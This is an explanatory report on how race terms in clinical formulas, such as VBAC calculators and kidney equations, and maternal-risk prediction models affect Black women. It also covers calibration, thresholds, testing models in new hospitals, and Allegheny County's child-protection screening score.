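*Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, by Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues for New York City's health department, describes a more dramatic comparison from a review of 302 women's charts (VBAC is vaginal birth after caesarean). Of the Black women who had given birth vaginally, 43.9% would have had an unfavourable score with race included and 12.1% without it. For Hispanic women the figures were 44.6% and 9.5%. But any change that raises scores will improve this measure, and a calculator that gave every woman 100%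 would reduce the share with unfavourable scores to zero in both groups. A fair test also has to include the women whose attempts failed and check calibration in each group.

Success rates still differ by race and ethnicity nationally. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, found that after the revision, attempts succeeded for 67.0% of Black women, 71.0% of Asian women, 75.0% of Hispanic women and 77.2% of white women. These rates are not adjusted for weight, blood pressure or earlier births, so they don't show that the new calculator is wrong for Black women. They do raise doubts about the old one, because the 2007 formula subtracted almost the same amount for Hispanic women as for Black women, yet Hispanic women's success rate is now only about 2 points below white women's. In the Nebraska-based study by Foley and colleagues, Hispanic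 women succeeded more often than others (77.2% against 68.5%).

#### Attempts and harm by race

Hikade and colleagues found that the revision had no measurable effect on how many women attempted or achieved a vaginal birth, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. After the change, each rate was between 0.99 and 1.04 times the rate expected from earlier trends.

In a study of 1,905 births in a single health system, Foley and colleagues found that the share of Black women attempting labour rose from 46.7% in 2017–2020 to 59.0% after the revision. The share of white women attempting labour rose about as much, from 27.9% to 40.0%, even though removing the race terms did not raise their scores, so something else probably caused most of the increase. Black women's success rate went from 61% to 66%, but only about 50 Black women attempted labour in each period, so that change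 could be due to chance.

Many clinicians may not have noticed the revision. Cron and colleagues surveyed 356 maternity staff at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals in 2022, and 125 replied. Of these, 65% used a validated calculator, 23% did not know that race had been removed from it, and 10% believed that race or ethnicity contributed to successful vaginal birth after caesarean. Other clinicians had stopped using the race terms before the revision, including some described by Rubashkin and colleagues who entered every patient as white.

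Attanasio and colleagues' results suggest that the old formula discouraged labour in a group that lost little by trying it. They estimated the rate of severe maternal morbidity for each type of birth, adjusting for age, weight, other illnesses and insurance. The unplanned caesarean rates below are their estimated increases added to the vaginal birth rates.

| Type of birth | Black women | White women |
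|---|---|---|
| Vaginal birth | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| Planned caesarean | 1.06% | 0.59% |
| Unplanned caesarean | 1.85% | 1.33% |

In this sample, about 60% of Black women's attempts at vaginal birth succeeded, compared with 67% of white women's. Weighting the rates by these proportions gives a Black woman a risk of about 1.04% if she attempts labour, almost the same as if she has a planned caesarean. A white woman's risk is about 0.83% if she attempts labour and 0.59% if she has a planned caesarean.

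The estimates are imprecise, and doctors may advise a planned caesarean for women whose illnesses are missing from the records, which would make planned caesareans look more dangerous than they are. The higher risk among Black women with planned caesareans still needs an explanation, because the operation avoids the hazards of labour.

### Anaemia, kidney function and other race corrections

Doctors usually diagnose anaemia in pregnancy when haemoglobin is below 11 g/dL in the first or last three months, or below 10.5 in the middle three. Until 2021, ACOG's guidance included a cut-off 0.8 g/dL lower for Black women, based on a 1993 recommendation from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. Under that rule, a Black woman with a haemoglobin of 10.5 at 36 weeks was not considered anaemic, but a white woman with the same result was and would normally get iron. The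 Black woman could then go into labour less able to tolerate blood loss.

Average haemoglobin is lower among Black Americans, partly because of inherited traits that iron does not treat. But iron deficiency is also more common among them, and a cut-off based on the group's average treats some of that deficiency as normal. A blood test for ferritin, which reflects the body's stores of iron, helps distinguish iron deficiency from the inherited traits without using race.

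Race correction in kidney medicine also made illness look milder. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because its developers had observed higher creatinine in Black patients than in others with the same measured kidney function. Kimani traces the usual justification to a racist presumption that Black people have more muscle. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose uncorrected estimate was 18 got a result of 20.9 and had to become sicker before qualifying. A 2021 equation leaves race out.

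*Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a table from the health-policy research organisation KFF, lists similar terms in formulas for lung function and heart disease. These terms did not all shift results in the same direction.

| Formula | Effect on a Black patient's result | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vaginal birth after caesarean | Lower chance of success | Pressure towards surgery |
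| Anaemia in pregnancy | Lower cut-off for diagnosis | Less treatment with iron |
| Kidney function | Higher function | Later specialist care and transplant, but easier acceptance as a donor |
| Lung function | Higher function | Missed disease and less access to disability benefits |
| Ten-year risk of heart disease | Higher risk | More prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol |

Race-free alternatives now exist for all five. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society endorsed one for lung function and the American Heart Association published one for heart disease. KFF's brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But as the New York survey showed, publishing a new formula does not ensure that every clinician knows about it.

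### The dispute over race as a variable

Opponents argue that race terms make the effects of social disadvantage look like biological facts. Kimani describes obstetric studies from the 1920s that treated white women's pelvises as ideal for childbirth and those of Black and Indigenous women as deficient, an idea that researchers still cite. A negative coefficient beside the word "Black" encourages the same view. The doctor who listed a patient's race between her weight and her age treated it as another physical risk factor.

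The coefficient may also reflect how staff treat women in labour. Whether an attempt "fails" depends partly on how long staff wait before operating. If they wait less time with Black women, the records will show a lower success rate for them, the formula will predict a lower rate, and a doctor who sees the prediction may operate sooner. Bervell and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The evidence for this is thin. Foley and colleagues found that staff more often gave the mother's condition, which included exhaustion, as the reason for ending a Black woman's attempt, but staff recorded that reason for only 11 women in the study.

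Rubashkin and colleagues note that, even without the race term, the new calculator treats every earlier caesarean as if it had been necessary, although Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary first caesareans. If a doctor ended a woman's first labour too early and recorded that it had stopped progressing, that record lowers her score for the next birth.

Critics have made the same objection to race-based rules meant to help patients. Draft guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence proposed considering induction at 39 weeks for Black, Asian and other minority ethnic women with uncomplicated pregnancies, compared with 41 weeks for white women. Opponents replied that the guidance used race in place of the social and medical factors that mattered.

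Defenders of race terms argue that a formula without them can be less accurate for the patients it is supposed to protect. If Black women succeed less often than white women with the same recorded inputs, for whatever reason, a race-free formula gives both groups the same average score. Suppose the 2007 rates are right and a quarter of the women like the two in the earlier example are Black and the rest are white. The race-free score for all of them is then about 65%, 12 points too high for the Black women and 4 points too low for the white women. A Black woman who would have chosen a planned caesarean at 53% might choose labour at 65% and be more likely to have an emergency operation than she believed.

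The Massachusetts estimates put her risk of severe complications from labour at about 0.97% if her true chance of a vaginal birth is 65%, and about 1.13% if it is 53%. Her risk from a planned caesarean is 1.06%. Even if the race-free score is 12 points too high, choosing labour over a planned caesarean changes her risk by less than one in 1,000, before counting the benefit of a vaginal birth for later pregnancies. Such a small difference is a weak reason to withhold the choice, and it makes a score a poor basis for a cut-off whether or not it includes race. She still has a good reason to want an accurate figure, because many women would like to avoid an unplanned caesarean after hours of labour.

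### A model that knows education but not race

Leaving race out can do much more damage when a high score brings help. For example, a model might predict death from pregnancy using education alone. In 2007–2016, Black graduates died at a rate of 40.2 per 100,000 births, compared with 7.8 for white graduates and 25.0 for white women who had not finished high school. If one in ten graduates is Black and the rest are white, the model gives every graduate a risk of 0.1 × 40.2 + 0.9 × 7.8, or about 11 per 100,000. Black women without a high school diploma died at a rate of 45.6. If they make up one in five women without a diploma and the rest are white, the model gives everyone in that group a risk of about 29.

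The model therefore rates a Black graduate at less than half the risk of a white woman without a diploma, although the Black graduate's actual risk is higher. A programme that offered home blood-pressure monitoring to every woman with a score above 20 would enrol the white woman but not the Black graduate. An audit by education group would not detect this error, because the score is right on average for graduates and for women without a diploma.

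Real models have more inputs, and some of them, such as blood pressure, could account for part of the difference. Measuring the causes of the extra risk would be better than using race as a substitute for them. But the gap persists after researchers adjust for income, education and recorded health, so the full list of causes is still unknown. Until it is known, a model without race is likely to underestimate the danger to some Black women, and those with degrees are the easiest to overlook.

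Adding race would raise the Black graduate's score from 11 to 40 and bring her into the monitoring programme. If a midwife-led birth centre used the same score and accepted only women below 20, adding race would exclude every Black graduate, including those in excellent health, and admit every white one.

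## Predicting childbirth complications in hospitals that serve many Black patients

Even a model that combined race, education and a full medical record would do badly at predicting which women will die from pregnancy, because so few do. Developers therefore predict more common events, such as haemorrhage or pre-eclampsia, using records from particular hospitals. A hospital that treats more Black women than those hospitals did cannot assume that the predicted risks are accurate for its patients.

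### Why death is nearly impossible to predict

At the 2024 rate, 44.8 Black women die of maternal causes for every 100,000 births. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would be excellent for maternity care. Among 100,000 Black women giving birth, it would flag about 36 of the 45 who die and miss the other 9. It would also flag about 10,000 women who survive, so only about one flagged woman in 280 would die. Among white women, whose rate is 14.2, the figure would be about one in 880.

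Black women had about 473,000 births in 2024. The model would have had to flag about 47,500 of them to identify 170 of the 212 women who died. A flag this unreliable could justify something cheap and harmless, such as a home blood-pressure cuff, but not an early induction. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.3% for one flag in ten to be correct at the same sensitivity.

Developers would also have very few deaths to learn from. Kilday, Tatum and colleagues (2026), in *A novel maternal prenatal risk index to predict mortality-weighted severe maternal morbidity*, analysed 7,174,412 deliveries at 864 US hospitals between 2016 and 2023. Only 433 of the women died before leaving hospital, or about one for every two hospitals over eight years.

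Some models predict death among women who are already gravely ill. *Risk prediction models for maternal mortality* reviews 38 studies with an average death rate of 10.4%. At that rate, a model with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would be right about almost half of the women it flags. One of the two best models in the review, CIPHER, applies to critically ill obstetric patients and has an AUC of 0.82. It may help an intensive-care team, but it applies too late to help decide who should get extra care during pregnancy.

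### What changes when a model predicts complications

For every maternal death, more than 100 women have a severe complication, according to *Maternal Vulnerability Index and Severe Maternal Morbidity*. In the 2023 data that Kilday and colleagues used for testing, 1.4% of Black women and 0.8% of white women had severe maternal morbidity. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before, one in ten Black women flagged would have severe maternal morbidity.

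But severe morbidity is a proxy for the risk of death, and it understates that risk for Black women. Their rate of severe morbidity in these data was 1.75 times the white rate, while their maternal mortality rate in 2024 was 3.2 times the white rate. A model that predicted severe morbidity perfectly would not account for whatever makes Black women more likely to die once they have a complication.

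The complications also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Kilday and colleagues cite a study of more than 18 million deliveries in which the three deadliest items on CDC's list identified 69% of in-hospital deaths, and the bottom seven together identified 2%. A model trained to predict whether a patient will have any complication on the list treats them all alike.

*Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* reports that 37.8% of the pregnancy-related deaths that state committees reviewed for 2022 happened between 43 days and a year after pregnancy. Most childbirth models, however, predict events during the hospital stay for the birth. The risk factors for complications after that stay may differ from those for complications during it. In the vulnerability study, which covered 6.5 million births in five states, severe complications in the 42 days after delivery rose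 with a woman's score on the index, but complications during the birth stay did not.

### The main models and their results by race

Kilday and colleagues turned their national data into a points score, the maternal Prenatal Risk Index. In Maryland, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Predict and Assess Disparities in Severe Maternal Morbidity* (Li, Alfonso and colleagues, 2025) predicted severe morbidity from hospital discharge records. *Machine Learning Models for Prediction of Maternal Hemorrhage and Transfusion* (Ahmadzia, Dzienny and colleagues, 2024) used records from 12 hospitals. *Machine Learning for Dynamic and Short-Term Prediction of Preeclampsia* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate New York team, predicted the disease a few weeks ahead.

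| Model | Births | Outcome | Method | AUC | Results by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Maryland | 261,226 | Severe morbidity, excluding transfusion | Penalised logistic regression | 0.80 | Rates of the outcome, not accuracy |
| Ahmadzia and colleagues | 228,438 (185,413 analysed) | Transfusion, or blood loss of a litre or more | Gradient boosting | 0.83 | No accuracy figures in the article |
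| Li and colleagues, New York | 58,839 | Pre-eclampsia in the next 1, 2 or 4 weeks | Gradient boosting | 0.81 to 0.87 at 34 weeks | In a supplement; one summary sentence in the article |
| Kilday and colleagues | 7,174,412 | Severe morbidity, weighted by risk of death | Ordinal regression, converted to points | 0.85 | A precision measure for each group |

#### Severe morbidity in Maryland

Of the 261,226 deliveries in Maryland between 2016 and 2019, 1,976 involved severe morbidity, or 76 per 10,000. Li and colleagues fitted a form of logistic regression known as LASSO, which chooses the weights that maximise

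Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] − λ Σ |bⱼ|

Here yᵢ is 1 if woman i had a complication and 0 if she did not, pᵢ is her predicted risk, and the bⱼ are the weights on the inputs. The first sum is larger when the predictions fit the records better. The second penalizes large weights, which pushes some of them to zero and keeps the model from fitting chance patterns. The researchers set the penalty's strength, λ, by testing the model on records they had held back.

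An ordinary logistic regression with 75 inputs fit chance patterns in its training records, so its AUC fell from 0.76 on those records to 0.71 on records held back.

With a shorter list of 18 inputs, LASSO reached 0.80 and ordinary logistic regression reached 0.69. That gain is surprisingly large, since a penalty should change little when a model has 18 inputs and a quarter of a million records. The published test counts are also odd because they include 1,591 women with complications among 13,070 deliveries, when about 99 would be expected at the state's rate. These problems make the model's reported sensitivity of 3% and positive predictive value of 64% hard to trust.

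The model's very low sensitivity is to be expected, because the researchers flagged only women with a predicted risk of at least 50%, and hardly anyone reaches that threshold when fewer than one woman in 100 has the event. Li and colleagues suggest that the model suits initial screening, but a screening test has to catch most cases, and this one misses nearly all of them.

Black women had severe morbidity in 112 of every 10,000 deliveries, 2.03 times the white rate of 55. The article does not give the model's accuracy for either group. The model's 18 inputs include the share of the hospital's deliveries that are to minority women, but not the woman's own race. Unless the penalty reduced the weight on that share to zero, two women with identical health could get different scores because the share differs between their hospitals.

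#### Haemorrhage

Ahmadzia and colleagues analyzed 185,413 women who gave birth from 2002 to 2008, 22% of whom were Black. About 5.6% had a transfusion or lost at least a litre of blood. The best of the seven methods was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Of every 1,000 women in the test records, it flagged 368, including 50 of the 56 who had the outcome, so 13.5% of the women it flagged had the outcome. Logistic regression identified 46 of the 56, with four fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

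Some of the model's most important inputs describe the hospital more than the woman, including the type of hospital, the use of an anaesthesia nurse, and how staff increased the dose of oxytocin during labour. An anaesthesia nurse's presence can help predict transfusion without causing bleeding, because it can indicate which of the 12 hospitals a woman is in and therefore how often staff there transfuse. When the researchers looked at each hospital separately, they found that several leading predictors of transfusion were specific to particular sites.

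The label could miss haemorrhages in women whose blood loss was not recorded, because the researchers filled in the median of 350 ml and counted these women as having had no haemorrhage unless they received a transfusion.

If Black women had the outcome at the average rate, the test records probably contained about 700 Black women with it. That would have been enough to estimate accuracy separately for Black women, but the article gives no such estimate.

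#### Pre-eclampsia

Pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that can damage the organs, is an important target for any model meant to reduce the racial gap. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* cites national death records in which Black women died of pre-eclampsia, or of the seizures it can cause, at about five times the rate of white women.

Li and colleagues in New York used everything on record up to a given week of pregnancy to predict whether doctors would diagnose pre-eclampsia in the next one, two or four weeks. They could repeat the prediction as new readings came in. Blood pressure was the strongest predictor, followed in the eighth month by laboratory results such as albumin, a blood protein.

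At Weill Cornell, where the researchers trained the model, its AUC for predicting pre-eclampsia within the next two weeks was 0.80 at 28 weeks of pregnancy, 0.87 at 34 and 0.76 at 38. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, the model at 34 weeks flagged 43% of the women who did not develop pre-eclampsia within two weeks, and only 1.8% of its flags were correct. At 36 weeks, when the disease is more common, 4.7% were correct. An extra blood-pressure check would be a reasonable response to such a flag, but early delivery would not.

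In these hospitals, 13.9% of Black women had pre-eclampsia, compared with 5.3% of white women. The article reports no substantial fairness concerns from its analysis by age and race, and gives the figures only in a supplement. The 907 cases among Black women could support a precise comparison of sensitivity, false-positive rate and calibration, which would be far more useful to a hospital than a one-sentence conclusion.

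*Improving preeclampsia risk prediction by modeling pregnancy trajectories* describes an earlier model from the Mount Sinai health system, which used 108,557 pregnancies and had an AUC of 0.92 at 37 weeks. Its accuracy was similar in two independent groups of patients. One of the two models predicts whether a woman will develop preeclampsia at all and the other whether she will develop it within two weeks, so the higher AUC does not make the Mount Sinai model better.

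#### The mortality-weighted index

Kilday and colleagues weighted each complication on the CDC's list based on how often women with it died in hospital, added up each woman's weights, and sorted the totals into four levels of severity. They then used ordinal logistic regression, which predicts an ordered category instead of yes or no, to estimate how strongly each of 46 conditions was linked to greater severity.

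The researchers gave each of the 28 qualifying conditions a point value by dividing its coefficient by the smallest one and rounding the result. For an abnormally attached placenta this is 4.19 ÷ 0.15, or 28 points. Chronic kidney disease scores 17, heart disease acquired before the birth 13, severe pre-eclampsia 8, and being 35 or older 1. A woman of 36 with chronic hypertension (2 points) and anaemia (2 points) therefore scores 5. Women who had no severe complication also averaged 5, while those at the most severe level averaged 30.

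Sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, adds nothing to the score. The researchers combined it with sickle cell trait, and the combined category's coefficient of 0.03 was too small for inclusion. The trait is much more common than the disease and usually harmless, so including it may have hidden the danger of the disease. A hospital with many Black patients would benefit from checking for this problem before relying on the index.

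The index is also less "prenatal" than its name suggests. Its inputs come from codes assigned at discharge and include premature birth, separation of the placenta and infection of the amniotic sac, which a midwife cannot know about at an early appointment. The AUC of 0.85 is therefore probably higher than the index would achieve in antenatal care.

The researchers reported the area under the precision-recall curve for each racial group, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. The new index improved on an older scoring system in both groups, with 0.269 compared with 0.223 for Black women and 0.202 compared with 0.156 for white women.

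This measure rises when the event is more common, even if the index separates sick from healthy women equally well. Black women's higher rate of severe morbidity could therefore account for the whole difference, so the figures can't show whether the index works better or worse for them.

The researchers did not report calibration by race. Across all women, the index overestimated risk for those with high scores. Kilday and colleagues regard this as safer than underestimating risk, but that depends on whether a high score leads to extra care or unnecessary intervention.

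### One threshold for different groups

A hospital usually sets one risk threshold for all patients. In *The Application of a Standard Risk Threshold*, Clapp, James and colleagues (2024) applied a single threshold for the risk of maternal morbidity to different subgroups of patients. Examining subgroups matters because an average across all patients can hide a threshold that catches most cases in one group and few in another.

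A shared threshold affects Black and white women unequally even when the model is equally accurate for both groups. In 2023, the rate of severe morbidity was 1.4% for Black women and 0.8% for white women. If the threshold gave 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in each group, about one in 10 flagged Black women would have a severe complication, compared with one in 16 flagged white women. The hospital would still miss 2.8 cases per 1,000 births among Black women and 1.6 among white women. Lowering the rate for Black women to 1.6 would require catching 89% of their cases, which the hospital could do with the same model only by flagging more Black women who stay well.

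### Moving a model to a hospital with other patients

Ahmadzia and colleagues describe an earlier haemorrhage model, built on the same data from 12 hospitals, that performed exceptionally well at first but far worse when other researchers tested it elsewhere. Such tests are uncommon. *Predicting postpartum haemorrhage* reviewed 16 studies that built models and found that only two tested theirs on independent data. It found no study that tested a model built by someone else.

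A model can fail in a new hospital by ranking women badly, which lowers the AUC, or by ranking them well but predicting risks that are too high or too low. The second failure is easy to overlook because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every woman's predicted risk would not change it.

#### Calibration overall

Overall calibration compares the average predicted risk with the share of women who have the event. Suppose developers build a haemorrhage model in a population where 1.5% of women haemorrhage, and a hospital uses it where 3% do. If the inputs do not capture what makes the second group's risk higher, the model predicts 150 haemorrhages per 10,000 births when 300 occur.

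The simplest repair is to add a constant to the model's intercept, the a in the logistic formula. The formula works on the natural logarithm of the odds, so the constant is

ln(0.03 ÷ 0.97) − ln(0.015 ÷ 0.985) = −3.48 + 4.18 ≈ 0.71

Adding 0.71 to each woman's predicted log-odds roughly doubles her odds. A predicted risk of 0.5% becomes 1.0%, 1.5% becomes 3%, and 10% becomes 18%. The women's ranking by risk stays the same, so the AUC does too. When predicted risks vary widely, doubling the average risk takes a slightly larger constant, because the highest risks do not quite double.

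Without the repair, an alert set at a predicted risk of 3% goes out only when a woman's true risk reaches 5.9%, so the threshold is higher than staff think.

Translational Science Benefits' *Maternal Morbidity at Duke and UNC Program Milestones* (2025) reports severe maternal morbidity in 1.75% of deliveries in North Carolina and roughly 1.2% nationally. Black patients in the state have 1.8 times the white rate. A model that predicts the right national total but cannot detect the reasons for North Carolina's higher rate would predict about two-thirds as many cases as occur there. Raising its predictions to match the state's rate would take a correction of about 0.38 on the log-odds scale.

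Some models need correction even in the hospital that built them. Developers often give rare cases extra weight by counting each one several times during fitting. If 5.6% of women have a complication and each case is counted 17 times, cases and non-cases roughly balance, and a woman with an average risk gets a score of about 50%. Ahmadzia and colleagues say their methods favoured positive predictions and therefore overstated the risk of haemorrhage. The New York pre-eclampsia model was also fitted with extra weight on cases. Staff shouldn't read such scores as percentages until someone has recalibrated them.

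#### Calibration slope

The total can be right while the individual risks are wrong. To check for this, an analyst fits a new logistic regression in the new hospital, with only the model's own prediction as input:

ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the predicted risk, a is the intercept, and b is the calibration slope. Perfect predictions give a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has fitted chance patterns in its original data. With a slope of 0.6 and an average risk near 3%, a woman with a predicted risk of 12% has an actual risk of about 7%, and one with a predicted risk of 1% has an actual risk of about 1.6%. CIPHER, the model for critically ill women, had a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.09, both close to ideal.

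An analyst can correct both errors by replacing each prediction with this equation's output. If the ranking is poor, only new weights or inputs will help.

#### Why a correct total may not help Black women

Suppose half of the patients at the second hospital are Black, and that 4% of Black women and 2% of white women have a haemorrhage. A model that cannot distinguish the groups gives both an average risk of 1.5%. Adding 0.71 to the log-odds raises both averages to 3%, which makes the predicted total number of haemorrhages correct. But the model still underestimates Black women's risk by a quarter and overestimates white women's risk by half.

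Separate corrections of about 1.01 and 0.29 would make the average predicted risk correct for both groups, but would also put race back into the formula. Either kind of correction can only be as accurate as the local count of haemorrhages, which may miss a larger share of Black women's cases.

#### The New York test

Li and colleagues applied their pre-eclampsia model from Weill Cornell, unchanged, at two other hospitals in the same system. The AUCs below are for predictions made at 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the false-positive rates are for predictions made at 36 weeks. Each prediction covers the following two weeks.

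| | Weill Cornell | Lower Manhattan | Brooklyn Methodist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 7.0% | 7.9% | 23.3% |
| Women with pre-eclampsia | 6.2% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| AUC, all inputs | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.806 |
| AUC, blood pressure only | 0.797 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| False-positive rate at 90% sensitivity | 44% | 53% | 54% |

The model could still rank women by risk at the other hospitals, but it did so least accurately in Brooklyn at most stages of pregnancy, although the researchers call its performance stable across the hospitals. To catch the same share of cases in Brooklyn, staff would have to flag about ten more of every hundred women who do not develop the disease. The extra inputs added 0.066 to the AUC at Weill Cornell but only 0.026 in Brooklyn, where a model using blood pressure alone did almost as well.

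Race may not be the reason, since more than three-quarters of Brooklyn's patients were not Black, and patients there were younger and heavier than those at Weill Cornell. Results by race within each hospital would help separate these explanations.

Refitting the model on the Lower Manhattan hospital's own patient records raised the AUC at 34 weeks from 0.834 to 0.871 and the positive predictive value from 1.6% to 3.1%. The researchers report a similar pattern in Brooklyn.

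Simpler scores may perform more consistently across hospitals. The obstetric comorbidity index adds points for a woman's age and existing illnesses. Kern-Goldberger, Srinivas and colleagues' *External validation of the clinical obstetric co morbidity index* reports that its AUC for severe morbidity ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 across the hospitals of a diverse health system, a difference that chance could explain. Patients' scores differed significantly between the hospitals. This is good evidence that the index ranks women about equally well in each hospital, but it does not show that a given score corresponds to the same risk in all of them.

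### Local testing

The tests of maternity models described here come from large health systems with their own researchers. The clearest example of a test in a hospital with many Black patients is the one at Brooklyn Methodist, which belongs to the NewYork-Presbyterian system. In North Carolina, researchers at Duke and UNC set out to build a shared dataset of illnesses and outcomes and apply the comorbidity index to it.

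Published studies don't reliably show what other hospitals do, because a hospital that checks a vendor's model has little reason to write a paper about it. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived areas are somewhat less likely to have predictive models. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* describes the evidence on external validation of such models, and on their equal performance across groups, as limited. dos Santos and colleagues found that few models had been externally validated in racially diverse or low-resource populations, although AUCs were often above 0.95.

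A hospital can run a basic test of a model on its own records without a research department. At a hospital with 3,000 births a year, where 3% of women have a haemorrhage and the model predicts 1.5%, staff would count about 90 haemorrhages against 45 predicted. Allowing for chance, the true ratio of actual to predicted haemorrhages would lie between about 1.6 and 2.5, so one year of records would be enough to detect the error.

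Testing separately for Black women takes longer. If they account for a third of the births and a third of the haemorrhages, the ratio for them would lie between about 1.4 and 2.9. That would be enough to detect an error this large, but not a smaller one. Severe morbidity is even harder to test because, in a hospital with 800 births a year, 320 of them to Black women, about four or five Black women would have it each year.

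Small hospitals are common enough for this to matter. In Kilday and colleagues' data, 17% of deliveries took place in hospitals with fewer than 1,000 a year. These hospitals could combine their records to test a model if they first check whether their event rates are similar.

A model also needs to be tested more than once. *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Risk With Second-Trimester Data* describes a model that its developers built for their own practice, using information available by 24 weeks of pregnancy. They tested it on later patients but warn that it may need recalibrating if the patient population continues to change.

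### Models tried in practice

To find out whether a model makes anyone safer, researchers have to use it in care and count the complications.

*The Impact of Implementing an Obstetric Co-Morbidity Scoring System during Delivery Admissions*, by Kern-Goldberger, describes a University of Pennsylvania project to use the comorbidity index in routine delivery care. Kilday and colleagues report that the project, which used the score to raise awareness of risk and prompt targeted responses on a labour ward with many high-risk patients, did not lower the rate of severe morbidity.

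There are several possible reasons. Staff on such a ward may already know which women are very ill, so a score based on recorded illnesses would add little. The index also misses many women, and Kilday and colleagues cite studies in which more than 40% of those who had severe morbidity scored zero. Because severe morbidity is rare, a study could also miss a modest benefit.

The index also did not do well when researchers used it to decide which women should transfer to the highest level of maternity care. It correctly identified many low-risk women but missed a meaningful share of those who may have needed the transfer.

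The evidence on haemorrhage is more encouraging. Ahmadzia and colleagues cite a study in which rates of haemorrhage and transfusion fell after a hospital began assessing women's risk on admission. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same period, such as new drills or a different way of estimating blood loss, could also explain the fall.

A randomised trial that avoids that problem is under way. Its sponsor is Holly Ende, the Vanderbilt anaesthesiologist who studied uterine atony. The planned enrolment is 10,000 women, according to Tundra Space's *Logistic Regression Prediction Model vs. Standard of Care*, a copy of the trial's registration. One group gets the standard risk assessment. The other also gets a prediction from a model with 21 inputs, and clinicians see an alert with recommendations when the predicted risk of haemorrhage is 3% or more.

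The trial began in January 2025 and should finish in July 2027. CenterWatch's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage* listed it as still recruiting in late September 2025.

Even a trial with a clear overall result may not show whether Black women benefit. Suppose that the trial's two groups are equal in size and that 5.6% of women haemorrhage under standard care, as in the 12-hospital data. An overall fall of about 0.9 percentage points would then be statistically significant. If a fifth of the women are Black, the rate among them would have to fall by about 2 points, or more than a third, to be statistically significant.

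## How a score becomes an automatic decision

In the Vanderbilt haemorrhage trial, a high score triggers an alert, and a clinician then decides what to do. Some institutions instead tie a score to an action that goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The hospital that automatically made patients with the highest predicted costs eligible for extra care did this. One of the most closely studied examples involving young families comes from child protection.

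### The chain in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A county worker called a screener receives reports of possible neglect and decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Medical staff make about 9% of these reports, and 15% concern a family with an infant.

According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the tool calculates a score from county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records, and the child's birth record. It does not use race as an input. The score, a number from 1 to 20, reflects the estimated chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates.

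If the score is above 17 and a child in the family is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. An investigation becomes the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the software recommends closing the report, but the screener can send an investigator without a supervisor's approval.

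The investigation also creates new records. The software uses them to calculate the family's score if anyone reports the family again.

### Thresholds and queues

A threshold can be a fixed level of risk or a fixed number of places. Allegheny County has a second score that uses the latter, for its Hello Baby programme, which offers help to families with newborns. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes how software scores each birth after six weeks unless the mother opts out. The model predicts whether the county will remove the child before the age of three. A score of 20 puts a family in the top 5% of births, about 660 families a year.

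Such a score determines a family's position in a queue. If the model underestimated every family's risk by half, the same 660 families would still come first. With the same error, a programme that accepted every family above a fixed risk would accept far fewer than intended. An error that affects only one group changes the order of the queue. If a Black mother's true risk is 10% and the model estimates 7%, she is placed behind a white mother whose risk the model correctly estimates at 8%, and may lose a place in the programme to that mother.

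The people who run a programme decide which scores qualify for help. Lysy reports in *Hello Baby* that the county at first offered its most intensive help only to families with a score of 20, then included those with 19 after analysing its data and hearing from the community. That roughly doubled the number of eligible families without changing how the model ranked them. In hospitals, managers usually make this decision. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that the leaders who buy, deploy and monitor these tools have the most direct influence on whether disparities narrow or widen.

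### What an error costs

Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the Hello Baby model on 13,155 births not used to train it. The county removed 19.9% of the 5% of children with the highest scores from their homes before the age of three, and these children made up 54% of all removals. (The article's abstract swaps the two figures.) Among 1,000 births, the model would flag 50 families, and about 10 of them would have a child removed. About 8 other children would be removed from families it did not flag.

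When a high score leads to an offer of help, the 40 families flagged in error can decline it. Lysy lists cooked meals, family coaches and faster access to childcare and housing assistance. The main harm from flagging these families is that they may take places other families need more, but missing 8 families is the more serious error.

If the county sent the same list to its investigators, officials would visit the homes of 40 families, and perhaps question their children's teachers, though no child would be removed. False positives would do much more harm than when the list is used to offer help. A score that is too high for Black mothers would bring them more offers of help under one use and more investigations under the other. Auditors should therefore look first at the missed cases in each group when a score is used to offer help, and at false positives when it is used punitively.

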